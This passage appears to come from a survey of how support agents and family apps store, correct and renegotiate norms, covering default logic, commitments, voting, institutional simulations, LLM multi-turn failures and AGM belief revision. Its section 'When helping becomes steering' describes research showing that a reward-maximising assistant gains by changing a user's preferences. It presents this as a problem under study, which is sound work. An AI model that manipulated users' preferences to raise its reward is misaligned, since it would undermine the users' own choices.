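Both rules apply, but K allows only one workout, so the agent finds two extensions (sets of conclusions it could consistently hold), one with the run and one with the rowing. The user prefers running, so the agent recommends a run. If K included rain, the first rule would not apply and the agent would suggest rowing, even though nobody had listed rain as an exception to a schedule. The ranking comes from ordered default logic, which *Defining an Adaptable Framework for Behaviour Support Agents in Default Logic* (Wolff, de Boer and colleagues,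 2024) had already adopted so that users could update an agent's beliefs directly.

An assistant could store the ban on sharing as a default for Karli. An entry in K that gives her husband access to her prescriptions would then block the ban for him and leave it in force for everyone else.

Corrections from users are often ambiguous. "I don't want to go running because it is raining" may mean that the agent has missed the rain, that the user would rather avoid running in the rain, or that running in the rain is out of the question. Wolff and colleagues designed a dialogue to find out which. The agent states the goal, the recommended action and the context it relied on, and the user picks the part that is wrong. If that part does not follow from K, the agent also asks what the user would want instead. It then searches for the cause:

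| What the agent finds | What it shows or asks | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| The disputed point follows from K | The smallest set of entries that implies it | Remove the wrong entry |
| The user's alternative was possible but ranked lower | The preference that decided against it | Change the preference |
| No rule leads to the alternative | When it should apply and how it ranks | Add a rule |
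| Earlier conclusions exclude the alternative | The smallest set of entries that excludes it | Dispute one of them, which restarts the search |
| A rule for the alternative exists, but its condition is not met | The missing condition | Assert the condition, or ask why it fails |

If the agent has only missed the rain, the search ends in the first row and the user's preferences stay unchanged. The dialogue's questions concern one recommendation at a time, so people may find them less irritating than being asked whether they value comfort. Wolff and colleagues have not yet tried the dialogue with users, so this is untested.

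The design doesn't yet distinguish lasting changes from temporary exceptions, as the birthday surprise would require. It also lets users alter any entry, including those their safety depends on. It has no equivalent of the shopping robot's "suppose", because the agent would have to recompute its advice for every hypothetical change.

### Working out norms from values

A user of either system has to state or correct rules one by one. *What should I do?* (Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk, 2018) describes a program that calculates them from the user's values. Each action gets a number for each value it affects, positive if it promotes the value and negative if it demotes it. Circumstances raise or lower these numbers. For a man with a bad back, carrying an umbrella scores −1 for health. Rain adds 3, because he may catch a cold without the umbrella, so carrying it on a wet day scores 2.

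The program then adds up the numbers for an action. A positive sum makes the action obligatory, a negative sum makes it forbidden, and zero makes it permitted. The program calculates the sum first for ordinary circumstances, then for each special circumstance alone, then for combinations of them. It stores a further norm only where the action's status changes.

Tielman and colleagues apply the method to a driver deciding whether to take sunglasses. Suppose that taking them scores 1 for safety and −1 for punctuality, that bright sun adds 2 for safety, and that running late subtracts 1 for punctuality:

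| Circumstances | Sum | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 1 = 0 | The driver may take sunglasses |
| Bright sun | 0 + 2 = 2 | The driver must take them |
| Running late | 0 − 1 = −1 | The driver must not take them |
| Bright sun and running late | 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 | The driver must take them |

When several norms apply, the one with the most circumstances takes precedence, following the legal principle that a specific rule overrides a general one. The last row is necessary because the norms for sun and for lateness are equally specific and contradict each other.

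*Deriving Norms from Actions, Values, and Context* (Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk, 2019) extends the method to choices between alternatives, such as two routes to the doctor. The route with the higher score becomes obligatory and the other forbidden, but if they tie, both are permitted. If route A scores 2 for safety but loses 5 late at night, its score drops to −3, and the program may recommend route B instead. When the user's values change, the program recalculates all the norms. The user can still enter a norm by hand, and the program can check it against the others.

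The arithmetic depends on the strong assumptions that safety and punctuality can be measured on one scale and that circumstances are independent of each other. For example, an umbrella is useful in rain, and a gale on a dry day doesn't matter if the umbrella stays folded, but in rain and a gale together it may turn inside out. Adding separate weights for rain and wind cannot represent this interaction. The method also cannot represent duties to other people, which most family agreements contain.

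The main difficulty is that someone has to supply the numbers, and people don't usually think of a street as scoring 2 for safety. Tielman and colleagues suggest asking users about their habits, but people who use a support agent often want to change their habits. The focus groups disliked the more direct questions about values.

### Goals that emerge over several messages

These systems accept a limited range of sentences or answers. A language model accepts anything a user types, but its only record of what the user wants is the conversation itself, unless a developer adds a separate store. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when a request emerges bit by bit.

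The researchers took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces that together contain the same information. One original instruction asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and later messages add his speed, his target and the melting. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The tasks were writing Python code, querying databases, issuing commands to other software, solving arithmetic problems, describing tables and summarising documents. Each of fifteen models attempted every instruction ten times in each condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations in total.

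Laban and colleagues found that every model they tested did worse when the instruction arrived in pieces, by 39% on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for issuing commands fell from 97.8 to 36.3 out of 100. As a control, they put all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list. The models then kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording involved in splitting the instruction explains little of the loss.

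Laban and colleagues measured models' ability and consistency separately. For each instruction, they took the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores as its aptitude, and the distance between the 90th and 10th percentiles as its unreliability. When the instruction came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but a good run and a bad run on the same instruction differed by about 50 points. They tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then build on their own mistakes. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, so they may overlook an exception that a parent mentions halfway through.

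Repeating the user's messages helped only partly. The following scores are GPT-4o's averages over four of the tasks:

| How the model received the instruction | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| In pieces, with a full restatement at the end | 76.6 |
| In pieces, with each message repeating the earlier ones | 65.3 |
| In pieces | 59.1 |

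In the second and third rows, the user's last message contains the whole request, so the 14-point difference must come from the earlier messages, including the model's own replies.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a model's own earlier replies on five models, among them GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five still did worse when instructions were divided across turns. The loss ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for the much smaller Qwen3-14B, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then replayed finished conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last answer again. The average gain was only 0.027, but scores for issuing commands rose by 0.223 while scores for code fell by 0.133, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are worth keeping. On tasks with right and wrong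 answers, the replacement corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, so removing all of a model's replies is a poor general remedy.

Newer models still lose accuracy over several turns, but less than older ones did. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated its test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a drop of 33% instead of 39%, with some models losing only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested questions that require several facts and found that retrieval improved the answers, but every retrieval method still did worse over several turns.

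Conversations with real patients show a similar decline. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on patients' opening questions and 59.0 on their first follow-up questions. This comparison is less controlled because the follow-up questions may be harder.

The simulated users in Laban's test only add information. They never withdraw a request or change their minds, and by the end of every conversation they have provided all the necessary facts. Laban expects people who change their minds to cause steeper drops. The published figures therefore measure how well models follow a goal that is revealed gradually, which is easier than following one that changes or working out which of two contradictory instructions still applies.

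Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to summarize everything they have told it, then take that summary into a new conversation. An assistant with an explicit store of goals and norms could do this for them by giving the model the current entries as one list before each decision, without the old replies, much as in the control condition that kept 95% of performance. This would help only if the assistant had stored the right entries, which none of these experiments measured.

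### When helping becomes steering

An assistant that helps people work out what they want can also change what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this worry a mathematical form. Standard reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward function. They write the reward as R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences, and they let the program's actions alter θ as well as the outside world. A natural aim for an assistant is then to maximise the total of the rewards as the person experiences them at each time t, in state s and with action a:

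Σ_t R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t)

Suppose John rates a week of yoga at 5 and a week of running at 2. If his assistant spends one week pressing him to run, he rates that week at 0 but each later week of running at 9. Over ten weeks, leaving him to do yoga gives 10 × 5 = 50, and pressing him to run gives 0 + 9 × 9 = 81. An assistant that maximises this total will press him, although nobody programmed it to change his mind. By John's original ratings, the ten weeks of pressing and running are worth only 0 + 9 × 2 = 18.

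Judging everything by the original preferences would remove the incentive, but the assistant would then keep recommending yoga even if John grew tired of it for reasons of his own. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what it would mean to serve a person whose preferences change, and find that each one either leaves room for undesirable influence or makes the assistant too cautious. Shorter planning horizons help to some extent. If John's assistant looked only one week ahead, it would compare 0 with 5 and leave him alone. But an assistant that plans one week at a time is of little use for a longer-term goal, such as getting fit by summer.

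Chen and colleagues see open conversation as part of the answer to manipulation. They adopt an account on which manipulation gets into a person's decision-making instead of engaging with the person straightforwardly, as a dialogue about goals does. This answers the concern about covert tracking better than the concern about a persuasive speaker. One focus group participant said that a question weighing health against comfort made them feel guilty. The same sentence can elicit a value and push the user towards it, and Chen and colleagues warn that persuasive technology can exploit emotional moments.

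The default-logic agent has a stronger defence because its explanations are meant for the user to scrutinise, not to convince him, and he makes the changes himself. It also gets no extra reward when he changes his mind, so it lacks the incentive in Carroll's model. The alternatives it lists may still influence him, but an outsider can inspect its rules and see what changed. Developers who train a language model on users' approval can't rely on this defence, because a user whose tastes have become easier to please will approve more often.

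Some people also ask to be influenced. A man who installs an exercise coach wants it to push him to exercise on a wet evening, and an assistant that never tried to change his mind would fail him. Chen and colleagues leave open whether an agent should serve what the user wants now or what he needs for his long-term goals. A reasonable compromise is to let him decide in advance how hard it may push, provided he can stop it later. One participant would uninstall an app that kept going after being told to stop. A child may not have that option. If a father sets up a location app to persuade his daughter that constant tracking is normal, the app is influencing her at his request rather than her own.

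## Who may change a norm, and how people reach and amend an agreement

An app that serves a family takes instructions from several people, so it needs rules about whose instructions to follow. A norm stops regulating behavior when people can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient. If Mary can delete her nine o'clock curfew at five to nine, she never violates it. If her father Peter can tighten it at any moment without telling her, she can't plan her evening around it.

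### Rules of change

A rule of change is a norm that specifies who may alter other norms, when and how. The term comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who used it for the rules that let people make new laws and repeal old ones.

The rights to propose, approve and repeal a norm are separate, and a family could give them to different people. For example, anyone might be allowed to propose a norm about Mary's location, but both parents might have to approve it. Only Mary might be able to repeal a permission that lets people outside the household see where she is. If only her parents may propose norms, Mary can't suggest alternatives to a rule she dislikes and can at most refuse it.

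A designer also has to decide what happens when someone oversteps. *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, by Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, separates power from permission, as eFLINT does, so an act can be forbidden and still take effect. In their model, a non-member's request for resources has no effect, because non-members lack the power to make one. The officer who expels members can have the power to expel anyone, but permission to expel only those whose offences have reached a set level. In a family app, if an aunt has no power over the curfew, nothing happens when she types in a new one. If Peter has the power but has promised to consult Mary's mother first, a curfew he sets without consulting her still applies, but he has broken his promise.

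The power to change a norm can depend on other norms, which can also change. King, Dignum and Jonker imagine a country where both a monarch and a parliament can change the law. The monarch orders everyone to paint their fences white. Parliament then retroactively repeals the monarch's power to make laws, which also undoes the fence order. To handle such a case, a program must store the authority behind each norm as well as its content. King and colleagues also point out that a change can be invalid because of its effects. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, rules out changes that would make people's past actions criminal, so a program would have to work out the effects of a change before accepting it.

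### Layers of rules, and whether the top one must stay fixed

From 2009 onwards, the computer scientist Alexander Artikis developed a framework in which agents can modify the rules of a system while they are using it. He arranged the rules in layers, called protocols. An object protocol governs everyday business. While it is running, participants can start a meta-protocol to modify it, and they can start a meta-meta-protocol to modify the meta-protocol. A family's layers might look like this:

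| Level | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Everyday conduct | Peter may see Mary's location from seven to nine |
| Meta | Changes to everyday rules | Mary and both parents must agree to new hours |
| Meta-meta | Changes to the procedure | Both parents decide when Mary gets a say |

Transition protocols connect the levels. They determine when someone may start a meta-protocol, who has which role in it, and which parts of the lower level it can alter. Artikis calls the alterable parts degrees of freedom. For example, a club might admit applicants either by fixed criteria or at an officer's discretion, and expel members either by a vote or at an officer's discretion. Admission and expulsion are then two degrees of freedom with two values each, so the club has four possible sets of rules. The framework also defines a distance between any two sets, which can represent the resources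 needed to change from one to the other.

A designer can check all four combinations before the system goes into use, which would be impossible if members could write any rule they liked. But members can choose only among options that someone foresaw. If the designer of a family app let members change the hours and the recipients, but not the reasons for staying silent, a relative could not add the birthday exception at any level.

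Every layer of rules needs another above it to govern its changes, and a program can't have infinitely many. Pitt and colleagues stop the regress by fixing who occupies the leading role and how the members count votes at the highest level they model. They took the layers from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities treat some rules as fixed for the time being while they change others. People can still change the fixed rules in another forum, but this usually takes more effort, and Ostrom found that the added difficulty helps people form stable expectations. Pitt and colleagues accordingly note that in practice both of their fixed points could be open to change.

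Nomic, a game that the philosopher Peter Suber devised in 1982, shows that even the top-level rules of a system can change. On each turn, a player proposes a rule change, and even the rules on how to change rules can be amended. Some rules start out as immutable, but players can make one of them mutable by a unanimous vote and then amend it like any other. During each decision, however, some rules must stay fixed, or the players could not tell whether a vote had passed. A family app has a further constraint because the family is subject to outside law. If a court has restricted one parent's access, for example, a household vote cannot restore it.

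### Commitments between two people

An agreement between two people needs less machinery. Researchers often model it as a commitment with four parts:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, content)

The debtor promises the creditor that the content will hold if the condition does. Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2017), in *Arnor*, a method for designing personal assistants, use the same structure with different labels. In one of their examples, a phone user is committed to her coworkers to keep her phone silent in meetings:

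C(phone user, coworker, place = meeting, ring = silent)

The formula shows who is accountable to whom. *Social Computing and Decentralized AI* (Singh, 2024) classes a commitment as a liability for the debtor and a privilege for the creditor. With an authorisation, the person authorised has the privilege and the other party has the liability. If Mary only authorises Peter to see her location, he may look, but she hasn't promised to keep her phone switched on.

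Six standard operations make up the life cycle of a commitment. In the examples, Mary has promised to tell Peter when she reaches the park.

| Operation | Who performs it | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The commitment comes into force | Mary makes the promise |
| Discharge | Debtor | The content comes true, which ends the commitment | Mary arrives and sends the message |
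| Cancel | Debtor | The debtor withdraws, perhaps at a penalty | Mary tells Peter she won't do it any more |
| Release | Creditor | The creditor frees the debtor | Peter tells her she needn't bother |
| Assign | Creditor | Someone else becomes the creditor | Peter asks her to tell her aunt instead |
| Delegate | Debtor | Someone else becomes the debtor | Mary's brother agrees to send the message |

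The second column is in effect a small set of rules of change. Release does not harm the debtor, who only loses a burden. Cancellation deprives the creditor of something he may have relied on, so designers often attach a penalty or require his consent. The app that Kayal and colleagues tested had neither safeguard, so a child could cancel her promise whenever she wanted.

Assignment needs more caution in a family than in commerce. Someone who owes 100 euros may not mind which bank collects it, but someone who shares her location usually cares a great deal who sees it. An app should therefore not let Peter pass his place as creditor to an aunt unless Mary agrees. Delegation raises the same problem for the creditor. If Peter has promised to collect Mary and hands the job to a neighbour, Mary may trust her father but not the neighbour.

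### Renegotiating with two parents

Suppose that Mary has promised to share her location with Peter and with her mother, Ellen, from seven in the morning until nine in the evening:

C1 = C(Mary, Peter, 07:00–21:00, Peter can see Mary's location)

C2 = C(Mary, Ellen, 07:00–21:00, Ellen can see Mary's location)

She now wants privacy at school. The family can renegotiate with four kinds of message: propose, counterpropose, accept and reject.

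1. Mary proposes that neither commitment should apply while she is at school.
2. Ellen accepts. Peter counterproposes that Mary should also send both parents a message when she leaves school.
3. Mary counterproposes that she will do so if neither parent passes her location on without asking her.
4. Peter and Ellen accept.
5. Peter releases Mary from C1 and Ellen releases her from C2. Mary and her parents create the new commitments.

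Between Mary and Peter, the new agreement consists of three commitments:

C3 = C(Mary, Peter, 07:00–21:00 and not at school, Peter can see Mary's location)

C4 = C(Mary, Peter, Mary leaves school, Mary sends Peter a message)

C5 = C(Peter, Mary, always, Peter asks Mary before passing on her location)

Mary and Ellen have three more of the same form.

The app should carry out the fifth step as a single operation. If the connection failed after the releases took effect but before the new commitments did, Mary's parents would have no commitment from her. If the new commitments took effect while the old ones remained, she would still owe Peter her location at school, because C1 covers those hours. The family must also decide whether an agreement reached at noon on a school day covers that afternoon.

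If Peter had rejected every version, Ellen could still have released Mary from C2, and Mary would then have been hidden from one parent at school and visible to the other. The commitments allow this because each binds only two people. If all three regard the arrangement as a joint agreement, the app also needs a rule of change that keeps every part of the old version in force until everyone has accepted the new one.

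### What families could express

*Normative Social Applications* (Kayal, 2017) develops a commitment model for location sharing in families with children of elementary school age. The thesis criticises existing services for giving people too little control. Apple's Find My Friends could notify one user whenever another reached a certain place, but it did so even in exceptional circumstances. Facebook and Twitter could not adopt a sharing rule that came from a user's friend or relative.

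To find out what families wanted, Kayal held focus groups with parents and children and ran cultural probe studies, in which participants record parts of their daily lives for the researchers. In the resulting model, values link a family's activities, concerns and limitations, and norms support those values, for example by easing a concern. Kayal then wrote a grammar for commitments about sending and receiving data. It could express nearly all the norms that parents and children stated in a further study, and an online study supported its usefulness and ease of use.

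These studies are good evidence that the commitment format covers what families want to say, but they provide less evidence about amendment. Participants stated norms, solved set scenarios or tried an app in a short session, whereas most of the difficulties in Mary's renegotiation arise after people have lived with an agreement for some time.

### Settling a norm among many people

Ten relatives form 45 pairs, so a larger group can't sensibly negotiate every commitment separately. Organisations solve this by bundling norms into roles. Singh, Arrott and colleagues describe such a design in *The Uses of Norms*, for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, 400-million-dollar American research project whose participants share instruments and data. Each role has qualifications, privileges and liabilities, and anyone who takes on a role accepts its norms. Participants can negotiate further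 norms while the system is running, and renegotiate them later. Two institutions that share resources can end their affiliation, but existing norms may restrict how they end it, for instance by forbidding either of them to abort experiments already under way.

Roles don't help when members disagree about what the norms should be. Voting settles the matter quickly, but the result can depend on how the group counts. Suppose that nine relatives are choosing when an app should share the location of a grandfather with dementia:

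| Number of relatives | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Always | Outdoors only | Emergencies only |
| 3 | Emergencies only | Outdoors only | Always |
| 2 | Outdoors only | Emergencies only | Always |

Under plurality voting, "always" wins with four first choices. In a runoff between the two leading options, "emergencies only" beats it five votes to four. Under the Borda count, with two points for a first choice and one for a second, "outdoors only" wins with 11 points against 8 for each of the others. Whoever chooses the counting method can therefore choose the norm. Pitt and colleagues let members vote on the method itself, one level up, but that vote also needs a counting method.

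Votes also leave out people's reasons. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that a ranking can record that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, but not why. A disagreement that people could argue about then looks like a difference in taste. They want richer models of values and norms that include such reasons, though they concede that these models are still mostly theoretical.

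Formal argumentation is an older way to include reasons. It treats a debate as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. In its most cautious version, a program accepts every argument that nobody attacks, rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeats this until nothing changes. The relatives might argue as follows:

- A: The app should always share his location, because he has got lost twice.
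- B: That would show everyone whom he visits, and he values his privacy. This attacks A.
- C: He knew that when he agreed to constant sharing last year. This attacks B.

No argument attacks C, so the program accepts it. C defeats B, the only argument against A, so the program also accepts A. If a daughter now reports that the grandfather withdrew his agreement last month, her argument defeats C. The program then accepts B and rejects A, however many relatives support A. The method can also fail to reach a decision. If one relative argues that safety outweighs privacy and another argues the reverse, their arguments attack each other and the program accepts neither.

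Jiminy, a proposal by Beishui Liao and colleagues, has further steps for such a deadlock. It is an advisory component for an autonomous system whose stakeholders may include its manufacturer, its users and the legal authorities. Jiminy stores each stakeholder's norms and first compares the arguments that follow from them. If this doesn't resolve the dilemma, it combines all the stakeholders' norms, which may produce arguments that none of them could have made alone. It applies rules on whose view takes priority in the context only if that also fails. Jiminy calculates the resulting "agreement" from stored norms, so the stakeholders may never have accepted it. Whoever writes the priority rules also decides the outcome in cases that the first two steps don't resolve.

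### Simulated institutions that choose their own rules

Edelman and colleagues list slow renegotiation among the reasons why institutions serve people badly, since democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades while technology changes faster. Pitt and colleagues ran simulations that suggest how costly a delay can be. They started from Ostrom's fieldwork in countries such as Spain, Switzerland and Japan, where communities managed shared resources themselves without dividing them into private property or handing them to a central authority. Ostrom identified eight principles behind the communities that lasted. Pitt and colleagues expressed six of them as logical rules:

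- Clear boundaries separate members from outsiders.
- Rules for sharing the resource suit local conditions.
- The people whom the rules affect take part in changing them.
- Monitors check the resource and its users, and are either users themselves or accountable to them.
- Sanctions increase with repeated offences.
- Members have cheap and quick ways to resolve disputes.

The simulated institution had 100 members, and 20 outsiders could also draw on its resource. The resource was a pool of up to 10,000 units that refilled at a rate that changed every 50 steps. Members could share it through a queue, with those at the front getting all they asked for, or through equal rations. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of principles and compared the total amount that agents obtained with a theoretical maximum. They did not count resources spent on monitoring.

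| Behaviour of members | Principles in use | What happened | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comply | Boundaries and sharing rules | A fifth of the institutions lasted more than twice as long as the rest | 39% |
| All comply | The same, and members vote on the sharing method | All survived to the end | Over 99% |
| Half take too much, and some make mistakes | The same, with voting | Four-fifths failed before step 140 | 38% |
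| As above | Monitoring added, with expulsion for a first offence | Very few failed, but far more than 50 members were out | 50% |
| As above | Graduated sanctions added | None failed | 77% |
| As above | Appeals added | Very few failed, and more members stayed | 79% |

When members did not vote, an outside authority chose the sharing method by the same process but reviewed it only every 50 steps, whereas members voted at every step. Pitt and colleagues attribute the difference between 39% and over 99% to the outsider's slow response. An outside authority that reviewed the method at every step might have done as well. The members also had little to disagree about, since they typically preferred the queue when the pool was more than three-quarters full and rations otherwise. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence for frequent revision than for self-government, and it doesn't test whether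 voting can reconcile people with different values.

The effect of monitoring depended on how members behaved. When every member complied, frequent checks used up so many resources that all the institutions collapsed before step 150, although they had all survived without monitoring. When half the members took too much, the same checks raised the total from 30% of the maximum to 65%. These results suggest that the right set of rules depends on members' behavior, which is a weaker conclusion than Pitt and colleagues' claim that the six principles are necessary and sufficient for an institution to last. Changing the rules also took no time or resources in the simulation, while real groups have to spend time on meetings and persuasion.

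### Language models that propose and vote on rules

Simulated members of this kind choose from a short list, but language models can write the rules themselves. In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) gave groups of models four legal dilemmas about AI, including a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every model proposed a rule, justified it, and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. A winning proposal earned 10 points, and a tie earned 5. All the models could see earlier proposals, votes, justifications and scores.

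Ten open models took part, including DeepSeek-R1, Llama 2 and Qwen3. Some groups contained all ten, and others contained five copies of the same model. In the mixed groups, 90 of 120 rounds produced a winner. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 rounds, Llama 2 won 16, and Llama 3 and Gemma 3 won one each. Models in mixed groups voted for themselves in 3 to 44% of rounds. The rate was often much higher in groups of copies, reaching 87% for Llama 2. When models could return a vote to a previous supporter, they did so 16% of the time in mixed groups and 45% of the time in groups of copies.

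Hota and Jokinen credit the mix of models with making the groups less insular, but the mixed groups were also twice as large. A model that votes at random picks itself 10% of the time among ten proposals and 20% of the time among five, so size alone accounts for some of the difference. Size also fully explains why votes connected 25% of the possible pairs in groups of copies and only 11% in mixed groups, a gap that Hota and Jokinen interpret as denser mutual support among the copies. Each model casts one vote, so five models produce 5 votes among 20 ordered pairs (25%) and ten produce 10 among 90 (11%), however they vote.

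Size can't explain why Llama 2 voted for itself in 87% of rounds, and some models clearly won more often than others. But those wins don't show that their rules were better, because the study did not assess the rules' quality or check whether rival proposals differed in substance. The experiment also omits the central feature of Nomic, the game it is named after, because the models could not amend or repeal a rule, change how they voted, or operate under the rules they had passed. Hota and Jokinen plan to add amendments and appeals, and recommend using models only to assist people who draft laws. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so their win rates are weak evidence about current systems.

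### Unequal power, absent people and lapsed consent

A fair procedure can still give one side all the power. If Mary's family decides by majority, her parents can outvote her every time. A rule that everyone must agree gives her a veto, but Peter can still threaten to take away her phone unless she accepts his terms. The app would then record her acceptance as if she had given it freely. Designers can limit the damage by making some protections, such as a ban on reading her messages, impossible to bargain away, and by placing them at a level her parents can't change alone.

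Power can also accumulate in a single office. In the institution that Pitt and colleagues describe, the head opens votes, declares the results, allocates resources, punishes offenders and decides appeals against those punishments. A rule obliges the head to declare the true result of a vote, but another member would have to check that the head complied. Splitting these tasks between people would be a simple improvement.

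An agreement can affect people who aren't party to it. Ajmeri and colleagues call them secondary stakeholders and require developers to identify them. An assistant's decision about whether Alice's phone should ring affects the caller, her coworkers in a meeting and strangers in a theatre, although none of them uses her assistant. When Mary shares her position with Peter, she also reveals the position of a friend who is walking home with her. The friend isn't the creditor of any commitment in the app, so he can't release, cancel or renegotiate anything. Even Ostrom's principle that affected people should help to change the rules may not protect him, because the group first decides who counts as a member. In the simulations by Pitt and colleagues, members received graduated sanctions, but outsiders had no vote or appeal and the program eliminated them for a first detected offence. An app could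 at least let people outside the agreement object, and could require the members to answer the objection before the norm continues.

Consent can end without anyone announcing it. An agreement that Mary accepted at eight may not suit her at fourteen, and her grandfather's dementia may progress until he can no longer confirm what he once agreed to. The standard life cycle of a commitment fits such cases badly because it treats withdrawal as a cancellation that may carry a penalty, whereas the GDPR requires companies that rely on a person's consent to make withdrawing it as easy as giving it. An app should therefore keep consent to tracking separate from promises such as sending a message after school, and let people withdraw it without a penalty.

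It could also give each consent an expiry date and ask for renewal. The family would then have to agree in advance on what happens if no answer comes. If Mary doesn't answer, ending her location sharing protects her privacy at little risk. For her grandfather, the same default could switch off the alert when he has become most likely to get lost. While he is still able to choose, he therefore needs to name someone who can decide for him.

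## What adding or repealing one norm does to the others

Suppose Mary's family has two rules for its location app: quiet mode is on at night, and the app sends no alerts in quiet mode. Together they forbid alerts at night, although nobody wrote that ban. If Ellen then wants an alert to wake her when Mary leaves the house, she can't delete the ban, because it has no entry of its own. She has to repeal one of the two rules, and either would do.

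In *Hierarchies of Regulations and Their Logic* (1981), the legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón and the logician David Makinson asked what a legislature should remove from a code to repeal something that follows only from several regulations together. Peter Gärdenfors was studying how people change their beliefs, and in 1985 the three published a joint theory, which logicians call AGM after their initials. Most later research has applied it to beliefs.

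### Expansion, contraction and revision

AGM represents a code, or a person's beliefs, as a set K of sentences that already contains everything that follows from it. If Cn(X) stands for all the consequences of X, then K = Cn(K). The theory has three operations:

- Expansion adds a sentence p and its consequences, even if the result is contradictory: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes p and enough other sentences that p no longer follows.
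- Revision adds p and gives up whatever contradicts it. One can build it from the other two by first removing the negation of p: K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

Expansion has only one possible result. Contraction can have several, so AGM lists postulates that any acceptable contraction must satisfy. These four matter most for norms:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Success | p ∉ K ÷ p, unless p is a logical truth | The repealed sentence really goes |
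| Inclusion | K ÷ p ⊆ K | A repeal adds nothing |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K | Repealing something that was not there changes nothing |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | Putting p back restores everything lost with it |

### Two ways to lift one ban

Let n mean that it is night, q that quiet mode is on, and f that alerts are forbidden. The family's rules are n → q and q → f, which together imply n → f. Ellen wants to contract by n → f, so she needs the largest parts of the code that do not imply it. Logicians call these parts remainders. The family's list has two:

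| Rule the family drops | Rule it keeps | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| n → q | q → f | Alerts come through at night unless someone turns quiet mode on by hand |
| q → f | n → q | Quiet mode still comes on at night, but it never stops an alert |

Both meet Ellen's request, and nothing in the two rules favours one over the other. Keeping only what the remainders share would avoid the choice, but here they share nothing, so the family would lose both rules. If the family has ranked its norms, the program can drop the lower-ranked one. Otherwise it should ask Ellen to choose between the two options.

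The result is different if the program contracts the full set K, with all its consequences, and not just the list. If the family gives up q → f, K still contains the weaker sentence (q ∧ ¬n) → f, so quiet mode still blocks alerts during the day but makes an exception for the night, which may be what Ellen intended. If the family gives up n → q, K still contains (n ∧ f) → q (if it is night and alerts are forbidden, quiet mode is on), which no family would write as a rule.

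### Why norms fit the theory imperfectly

Recovery depends on such leftovers, which is one reason logicians dispute it. Suppose the family deletes q → f from its list and later decides to ban alerts at night. The list now contains n → q and n → f, and alerts in quiet mode remain allowed during the day. Under AGM, the new ban would combine with the leftover daytime ban and restore q → f. People who repeal a broad rule and later adopt a narrow one would hardly expect the broad one to return.

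Inclusion, the AGM requirement that a removal add no conclusions, fails once norms have exceptions. *Changing Legal Systems* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2008) uses defeasible logic, in which a stronger rule overrides an ordinary rule that conflicts with it, and two conflicting rules block each other if neither is known to be stronger. Suppose that the app must send alerts by default and must not send them while someone is planning a surprise. If neither rule outranks the other, the logic draws no conclusion about alerts during the planning. Removing the sentence that a surprise is being planned adds the conclusion that the app must send alerts.

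A theory of belief also need not treat rules differently from facts. In an example from Governatori and Rotolo, a tax law makes anyone with a high income pay the top rate, and a taxpayer called Nino has a high income. If a program represents the law only by its conclusions in Nino's case, withdrawing the finding about his income can change the law itself, leaving a rule that everyone pays the top rate whatever they earn.

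Working from conclusions also obscures which rule produced each one. If A leads to B, B leads to C, and A also leads directly to C, then C should remain when the rule from A to B is repealed. A method that removes B and everything that follows from B also removes C.

*Discussion paper* (Broersen, Gabbay and van der Torre, 2012) describes norm change as second-order and obligation change as first-order. This matches the distinction between norm schemes and norm instances, which AGM lacks.

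In *Normative framework for normative system change* (2009), Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre kept AGM's postulates as a standard but replaced sentences with pairs (a, x), meaning that if a holds, x is obligatory. They replaced the consequence operator Cn with input/output logic, which keeps facts and norms separate by taking facts as input and giving obligations as output. Some AGM postulates then have no counterpart, because they refer to the negation or conjunction of sentences, and rules do not combine in that way. Other postulates can hold in some input/output logics but not all.

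Recovery is one of these. Suppose that the family bans alerts on all days and then repeals the ban for school days. It must drop the general ban, which implies the school-day ban, but it can keep a ban for all other days. If it later restores the school-day ban, the two partial bans together cover every day. The general ban returns only if the logic allows reasoning by cases, from "x on school days" and "x on other days" to "x always". In a logic without that step, no contraction can satisfy both success and recovery. Recovery therefore depends on reasoning by cases, and designers still have to decide whether to allow it.

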